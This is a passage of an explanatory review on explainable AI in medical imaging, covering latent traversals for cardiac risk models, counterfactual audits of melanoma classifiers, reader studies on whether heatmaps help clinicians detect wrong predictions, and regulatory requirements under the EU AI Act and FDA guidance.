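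The researchers used SHAP to find the numbers in the codes that most affected the prediction, then varied them from −3 to +3 standard deviations and decoded the results. Varying some of the MRI numbers changed one part of the heart muscle in the decoded images, such as the tip, while varying others changed the muscle more widely. For individual patients, the team made heatmaps that marked both scarred areas, which are bright on this type of MRI, and areas without visible scarring.

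The heatmaps are easy to misread as maps of risk. For each patient, the researchers took the ten numbers in the code with the highest SHAP importance, used gradients to map which parts of the scan affected each one, and averaged the ten maps. The gradients were computed from those numbers rather than from the predicted risk, so a region can be bright because it affects a number that lowers the patient's risk.

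The traversals depend on how well the decoder works, and it worked poorly for the MRI scans. The decoded scans had an average similarity to the originals of only 0.39 out of 1. Decoded ECGs matched the originals closely, with a correlation of 0.97, but the ECG codes alone predicted poorly. The MRI codes alone predicted better, with an AUC of 0.80, so the decoder was less accurate for the more useful codes. Kolk and colleagues warn that the numbers in the code may have no straightforward clinical meaning.

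### The heart a patient would be expected to have

A traversal needs a starting point, and the average heart is a poor starting point for a small woman of 75. In *A personalized time-resolved 3D mesh generative model for unveiling normal heart dynamics*, Qiao, McGurk and colleagues (2024) trained a model that generates a normal beating heart for a given age, sex, weight and height. They measured how far a person's latent code was from the code of that normal heart. This distance shows how unusual a heart is but not in what way, since a thickened heart and a stretched one can be equally far from normal.

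Brüggemann, Krymova and colleagues (2026), in *A Latent ODE Approach to Full-Cycle Biventricular Cardiac Motion Modeling*, decoded both hearts to see how they differed. They used MRI scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, of 72,386 volunteers who had no cardiovascular disease when scanned. Of these, 367 later developed heart failure. The input was a mesh of both ventricles with 5,806 vertices, followed through the whole heartbeat, and the latent code had 64 numbers.

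A small network predicts the average code $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and the spread $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ for people of a given age, sex and body surface area, which together form the list $\mathbf{u}$. If the person's own code is $\mathbf{z}$, the deviation is

$$\hat{\mathbf{z}} = \frac{\mathbf{z} - \boldsymbol{\mu}(\mathbf{u})}{\boldsymbol{\sigma}(\mathbf{u})}$$

calculated separately for each number. A Cox model turns the deviations into a risk score. The researchers trained everything on half of the volunteers and tested it on the other half. A standard clinical risk equation, refitted to these data, had a C of 0.704. Adding seven conventional heart measurements raised it to 0.764, and adding the latent score instead raised it to 0.785, a significant difference (p = 0.008).

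To see what a high score looked like, the team took the 1% of test volunteers with the highest scores. They grouped these volunteers by sex and by whether the left ventricle pumped out at least half of its blood with each beat, and chose a typical person from each group. For each person chosen, they decoded the expected heart and the person's own heart.

In the woman whose heart pumped normally, the wall of the left ventricle was thicker than expected throughout the beat, and the ventricle relaxed poorly. In the woman whose heart pumped weakly, the ventricle was enlarged, with both its inner and outer surfaces further out than expected. Both women had very high risk scores. A single global map of risk would blend the two patterns, and a projection might separate the women without showing how their hearts differed.

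These pictures are limited evidence. The researchers had already separated strong from weak pumping, so some difference between the two women was guaranteed, and a few typical cases can't show how common each pattern is. High risk also doesn't mean that the disease is present. About 180 people in the test half developed heart failure, and the highest-risk 1% contained about 360 people, so at least about half of that group had no recorded heart failure during follow-up.

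The pictures also show every difference between the person's heart and the expected one, including differences that don't raise the score. Researchers could identify the ones that do by moving the person's code back towards the expected code a few numbers at a time and recording when the score falls.

The decoder did fairly well. It placed vertices an average of 1.4 mm from their true positions, an error that matters more for a slightly thickened wall than for an enlarged ventricle. Hearts generated for people of different ages and sexes also reproduced the real trends in wall thickness and pumping. When the team trained the network five times from different random starting weights, the versions agreed closely on which volunteers had similar codes (average correlation 0.977). Brüggemann and colleagues caution that this agreement doesn't make the individual numbers in the code unique or physiologically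 meaningful. They add that UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than the general population and that the model needs testing elsewhere.

### Dermatologists examine counterfactuals

After their COVID-19 shortcut study, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* covers two smartphone apps, two classifiers from academic research, and a smaller version of a competition winner.

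The team first tried three kinds of saliency map, which showed little more than that a classifier seemed to rely on the lesion. Such maps cannot separate the effects of a skin lesion's darkness, number of colours and pigment pattern, because all three occupy the same pixels.

For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument, and another on 889 ordinary photographs. A generator receives an image and a target prediction, and training rewards it for three things:

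- The altered image looks real to a second network that tries to detect fakes.
- The classifier gives it the target prediction.
- Altering it back approximately restores the original.

The generator made a benign and a malignant version of each original image. Comparing the two versions with each other, rather than with the original, avoids mistaking the generator's general effects on image quality for differences that affect the classification.

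Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs without knowing which classifier had produced each pair or which version was meant to be malignant. They judged which image looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they saw. The five classifiers produced 960 pairs from 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
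| Darker lesion | More malignant, with one exception | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network | More malignant in three classifiers (dermoscopic images) | Yes |
| Brown spots on nearby skin | Depends on the classifier | Not in guidelines, but may indicate sun damage |
| Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in photographs | No |
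| Texture of nearby skin | More texture is more benign in two classifiers | No |
| Pink tint | Depends on the classifier | No |
| Darker nearby skin | More malignant in photographs | No |

ModelDerm was the exception for darker lesions. It was tested on dermoscopic images, a type it had never been trained on. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), the journal version of the audit, lists skin texture and colour balance as undesirable features. Colour balance depends on the lighting and the camera, so the same mole could get a different result if photographed with another phone.

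Darker nearby skin could be the most harmful of these features, but the counterfactuals can't show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone or lighting, because the generators may change both together. DeGrave and colleagues consider either possibility concerning, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

The audit also doesn't show how a classifier came to use a feature. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That would fit the photographs in which hair made a lesion look malignant, but hair usually had the opposite effect in dermoscopic images. Counting the hairy images among the melanomas and harmless lesions in the training data would test whether that data could explain either effect.

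### How well the audit's findings hold up

To confirm one finding, the researchers changed the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images without a generator. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This is strong evidence that the classifiers use colour. It also shows that a feature's frequency in counterfactuals is a poor guide to its effect. The dermatologists noted a pink tint most often for the competition-style classifier (42% of pairs), but the colour change had its largest effect on DeepDerm, lowering its output by an average of 0.17.

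In a separate test, the team checked whether a generator alters features that the classifier does not use. They trained a new classifier on images without added marks, then put a red dot on every melanoma image used to train the generator. An earlier version of the method changed the dot as well as the lesion, which would have wrongly suggested that the classifier used the dot. That version compared each altered image with real images that received the same prediction, and most of those with a malignant prediction had a dot. The updated version compared altered images with all real images and did not change the dot.

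DeGrave and colleagues conclude that every feature that differs within a pair is important to the classifier. The red-dot test doesn't quite support this, because a dot can appear on any image without making it look fake. Hair, sun damage and skin tone, however, occur in natural combinations, so a generator that has to produce realistic images may change a feature the classifier doesn't use in order to keep the combination plausible. DeGrave is more careful in the 2024 dissertation *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, writing that several features "may factor into" the decisions. The pink tint is the only feature in the table that the team changed separately from the others.

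The list may also omit some influential features, because dermatologists can record only differences they can see and describe. Only 92 of the 889 photographs passed the checks for both image quality and changed predictions with all five classifiers, so the results may not hold for images that the generators couldn't alter cleanly.

### Checking a decoder

A decoder can leave out something that affects the score. For a small step $t$ along the risk direction, the visible change is approximately

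$$D(\mathbf{z} + t\mathbf{w}) - D(\mathbf{z}) \approx t\,\mathbf{J}\mathbf{w}$$

where $D$ is the decoder and $\mathbf{J}$ contains the derivatives of its output with respect to the code. If the score depends on a number that the decoder ignores, the score changes and the picture doesn't. This could happen in 4Dsurvival, whose training allowed some of the code to serve survival prediction more than reconstruction.

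Researchers can check the decoded heart by sending it through the encoder again. If the altered code has a score of 3 but the decoded heart scores only 1.5, the picture is missing part of what raised the score. They should also compare the altered heart with one decoded from the unaltered code, since the decoder's errors would otherwise look like effects of risk.

Passing this check is not enough, because invisible changes to an image can also flip a classifier's prediction. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) therefore requires that very similar images also get the new prediction, and that the change follow the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive. Since these conditions are hard to verify directly, the paper measures how often a second model also changes its prediction. This helps to exclude invisible noise, but it's a doubtful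 test for an audit. If the first model relies on hair, an accurate counterfactual will change the hair, and it will fail the test unless the second model learned the same shortcut.

Some researchers compare the altered images with known disease. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, describes a method that adds disease patterns to brain MRI scans or removes them, and reports a high correlation with the true patterns. This shows that the images resemble the disease, but a classifier might still depend on something else. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) makes counterfactuals without using the classifier, because using it can bias the changes towards its shortcuts. This helps researchers study the disease but makes the method less useful for auditing the classifier, since an auditor wants to find those shortcuts.

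The best way to test a single feature is to change it alone, as the dermatology team did with colour. On a heart mesh, researchers could thicken the wall by 1 mm, keep the chamber the same size, and run the model again. If the score hardly changes, the decoded heart probably showed a thicker wall because thickening usually accompanies something else.

### Changing the score and changing the outcome

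Lightening a melanoma in a photograph may change a classifier's prediction from malignant to benign, but lightening the patient's skin wouldn't treat the cancer. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, a review of medical AI ethics, describes counterfactuals as turning a model's behaviour into "actionable levers", but these levers act on the model's score. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calculates the change from healthy to diseased using only the classifier, so it finds causes of the classifier's output.

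Realistic images make it easier to confuse what changes a classifier's output with what would happen to a patient's eye. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* produced retinal images that eye specialists could hardly tell from real ones. It suggests showing people with diabetic eye disease how their eyes might look after good or poor blood sugar control. But a classifier trained to recognize the disease has not learned how blood sugar control affects a particular eye. To learn that, a generator would need images of the same eyes over time, along with the patients' blood sugar measurements. Even then, patients with good control might differ in other ways that protect their eyes.

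The same applies to the woman with the thickened heart wall. High blood pressure can thicken the wall and also lead to heart failure in other ways, so a drug that thinned the wall without lowering her blood pressure might improve her score more than it reduced her actual risk of heart failure. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to the treatment and count how many in each group develop heart failure.

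## Do these explanations help clinicians?

Researchers test this with reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose cases with different kinds of help. A good study compares the same AI prediction with and without an explanation, because comparing AI plus a heatmap with no AI mixes the effects of the heatmap and the prediction. A good study also includes cases in which the AI is wrong, because an explanation that only makes clinicians agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong.

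### Accuracy with and without an explanation

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and when the heatmaps led neurosurgeons to change their answers, 31% of the changes were wrong.

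In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed this study and 50 others in which people evaluated explanations of medical-image models. They count 23 of 34 studies as showing a positive effect on diagnosis. That count is too high because it includes the neurosurgeons' study, in which nearly all of the gain came from the model's prediction. Another 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, covers 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

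Detailed explanations can also be worse than simple ones. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer diagnoses, the most detailed of which included maps of the tumour's location with confidence values. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the simplest one and found them harder to understand.

Doctors' opinions of heatmaps are much more favourable than these results. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. But trust is only useful when the prediction is right. In one study from the same review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier work in which clinicians expressed scepticism about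 AI advice but relied on it anyway.

Wagner and Schlippe surveyed physicians, most of whom wanted explanations, and also had them make diagnoses using several kinds of explanation. Half of the physicians trusted the AI's false diagnoses. Physicians made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps. The best format was a box around the finding plus a written report, but even then 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per format, so differences between the cases may explain some of the differences between formats.

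### Studies that found a benefit

The largest reported benefit comes from *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, in which three radiologists read 912 CT images. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read about 25% faster. However, each radiologist read the images first without heatmaps and then again with them, so familiarity could explain part of both gains. A heatmap centred on a nodule also shows radiologists that the model detected something there, so if the first reading did not include the model's prediction, the prediction itself could have produced much of the improvement.

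Better evidence comes from Gaube and colleagues (2023), who tested explanations of correct AI advice on X-rays. Physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited most, while experienced experts did not benefit significantly. Explanations may also harm inexperienced readers most when the advice is wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which lay people given explanations were more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. The results for lay people may not apply to junior doctors, but a hospital that plans to give explanations to its least experienced staff should first test how those staff respond when the predictions are wrong.

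The design of the heatmap also matters. In *Co-Annotator* (2026), trainee eye doctors asked for two or three main points of interest instead of a map of the whole image, with a reason for each, such as a suspected pocket of fluid and the model's confidence in it. They also wanted to be able to dismiss the overlay quickly. These are preferences, and the study did not find that the guidance made the trainees' diagnoses more accurate.

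### Can a heatmap protect doctors from a biased model?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether such explanations help clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

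Everyone first saw two patients without AI. They then saw six with a model's scores for the three diseases, from 0 to 100. For three of these patients the model was a standard one, and for the other three it was biased about one of the diseases. The trial registration, reproduced by Syfrah, lists the three biases:

- The pneumonia model gave a high score to every patient aged 80 or older.
- The heart failure model gave a high score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
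- The COPD model gave a high score whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

Half of the participants also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap whenever a score was above 50. The standard model's heatmaps could highlight relevant areas of the lung. The biased pneumonia model was actually trained to predict age, and its heatmaps highlighted features such as bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the score.

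Without AI, participants were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard | Heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | None | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased | Heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered accuracy by several times as much as the standard model raised it. Its scores were biased for only one of the three diseases, so if the whole loss came from that disease, accuracy on it fell by about 34 percentage points.

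Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which was not significant. The confidence interval, from −2.7 to 7.2, does not rule out a useful partial effect, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss. Jabbour's explanation is that the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A doctor who sees colour over the ribs and spine has to know that the colours mark the areas that influenced the model's score, and then conclude that bones are poor evidence of pneumonia.

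This test was easy in one respect, because the age model's heatmaps visibly highlighted areas outside the lungs. Chapagai and colleagues found, in a study without human readers, that the heatmaps of real false alarms usually look as plausible as those of correct ones. The test was hard in another respect, because participants saw only three patients with a biased model and had no outcomes to learn from. Doctors who use one model for months might notice that it diagnoses pneumonia in every 85-year-old patient, with or without a heatmap.

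Other studies also found that explanations did little to protect clinicians from incorrect AI advice. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without numerical descriptions. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eye movements and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, which suggests that explanations are unlikely to alert them to errors.

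### Boxes or example images?

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI diagnoses from chest X-rays. A local explanation was a box around the part of the image that supported the diagnosis. A global explanation was a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar. Three radiologists made both kinds by hand to imitate a good AI system.

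The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians from internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight X-rays, six with correct advice and two with incorrect, and saw only one kind of explanation.

| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with example images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes gave significantly better results when the advice was correct, and physicians spent less time on the advice (about 19 seconds instead of 23). When the advice was incorrect, the difference was not significant, but there were too few such cases to rule out a difference. If we take the figures at face value, boxes give better results overall unless the AI is wrong more than three quarters of the time.

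The advantage arose because boxes made physicians quicker to agree with the AI, whether its advice was correct or incorrect. The researchers call this speed of agreement simple trust. Physicians did not rate the advice with boxes as significantly more useful and were not significantly more confident in their diagnoses, so the effect would not have shown up in a survey. All the advice in the study came with an explanation, so the study can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

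The result also complicates a conclusion of Ud Din and colleagues, whose review does not include this study. They find that example-based explanations, such as similar past cases or counterfactual images, have more consistent benefits than heatmaps because they make doctors compare alternatives. Their strongest evidence is an experiment by Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) with 118 participants who were not medical experts, in which counterfactual X-rays increased trust and satisfaction more than LIME and another saliency method did. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) found that similar cases raised the accuracy of 16 clinicians from 78.8% to 80.9%. A single typical image that supports the AI's answer, as in the chest X-ray study, gives a doctor less to compare than several real cases or an argument for a different diagnosis. All of these are called "example-based", but they may have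 quite different effects.

Written explanations have the same problem. In a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, described in the report *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists did best when a language model gave its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made the radiologists more likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

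### Projections and regression maps

Almost all of this evidence concerns explanations of a single image. No reader study seems to have tested a regression map such as the one for 4Dsurvival, or a projection of a real network's latent codes.

The closest study is *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026). Ten radiologists staged lung cancer (judged how far it had spread) from PET-CT scans, which show both anatomy and metabolic activity. Each staged three patients, first alone, then with an AI recommendation, and then with an explanation. The explanations were a heatmap, a decision tree, and a feature plot meant to show patterns the AI had learned across many patients. A radiologist had prepared all the recommendations and explanations, and the researchers deliberately made one recommendation per participant wrong.

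Six radiologists liked the heatmap best, and most ranked the feature plot last. They found it abstract and hard to relate to their work. Yet the plot could reveal that the AI used an oversimplified rule based on distance from the main tumour, a fault that a heatmap would miss. Participants often blamed such faults on the explanation rather than the AI. The only change of stage after an explanation also followed the feature plot. One change is too few to show a benefit, but the low ranking doesn't mean the plot was uninformative.

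Baskerville and colleagues report that all three explanations were significantly useful. However, their test compared the ratings with 1, the lowest score on a five-point scale, so no rating could fall below the baseline. The feature plot was also a mock-up in one format, and a projection with one dot per patient might do better or worse.

A regression map needs a different kind of test. The heart-motion map is the same for every patient, so it can't warn a cardiologist that one patient's score is wrong. It might still help cardiologists understand the model. To test this, researchers could show them pairs of hearts and ask which one the model scores higher, with and without the map. If the map didn't improve their answers, it would be hard to justify calling the model interpretable because of it.

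### The dispute over false reassurance

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that doctors can't use explanations to judge whether to trust a prediction about an individual patient. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the prediction, but the doctor has to guess what feature in that area mattered. People tend to assume it was the one they would have used themselves, so the map seems to confirm their own view. The paper recommends thorough validation instead, at the developers' hospital and elsewhere, and warns against making explainability a requirement for clinical AI.

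Explanations can be useful to developers and auditors even if they don't help at the bedside. In the COVID-19 audits, researchers used saliency maps to find possible shortcuts, then confirmed them by altering images. This is hardly an objection to Ghassemi and colleagues, who accept the use of explanations for developing and auditing models. Baskerville and colleagues likewise suggest that the feature plot their radiologists disliked could be useful to regulators.

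However, validation can miss shortcuts that also work at other hospitals, and a doctor can't tell from a validated error rate of 10% which patients the model gets wrong. Chapagai and colleagues found that the model's confidence was a better guide to this than its heatmap.

The other reply is that people affected by a decision have a claim to reasons, whether or not reasons improve accuracy. A doctor who recommends surgery because of a risk score has to justify it to the patient and may have to defend it later. This is a serious argument for making models whose reasons people can state, but a weak one for heatmaps, because people have a claim to the real reasons, and "the model responded to this area" is seldom a reason. If nobody knows why the score is high, the doctor can say so and tell the patient how often such scores have been right.

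The later trials mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues' view that current heatmaps don't let doctors recognize wrong predictions. They don't show that every kind of explanation would fail, and the studies that tested similar cases and opposing arguments as explanations are worth repeating with more clinicians.

### What the law and device guidance require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have output that users can interpret and to be subject to human oversight, including the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output. It also calls for overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely on a system too much. The Act does not prescribe heatmaps or any other method of explanation.

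A heatmap alone would probably not meet these demands. To interpret a risk score, a doctor needs to know what outcome it predicts, over what period, for which patients and with what error rate. A heatmap shows none of this. Heatmaps also did little to help clinicians override the AI in the trials where its advice was wrong. Baskerville and colleagues present their results as support for explanations under the Act, but those results are mainly ratings, which are less relevant to oversight than the trials.

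The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a heatmap to an X-ray model doesn't remove the need for agency review. In 2024 the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and its logic when that is available. A heatmap could be part of the description of the logic, provided the manufacturer explains what the colours measure and has checked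 that they depend on the model.
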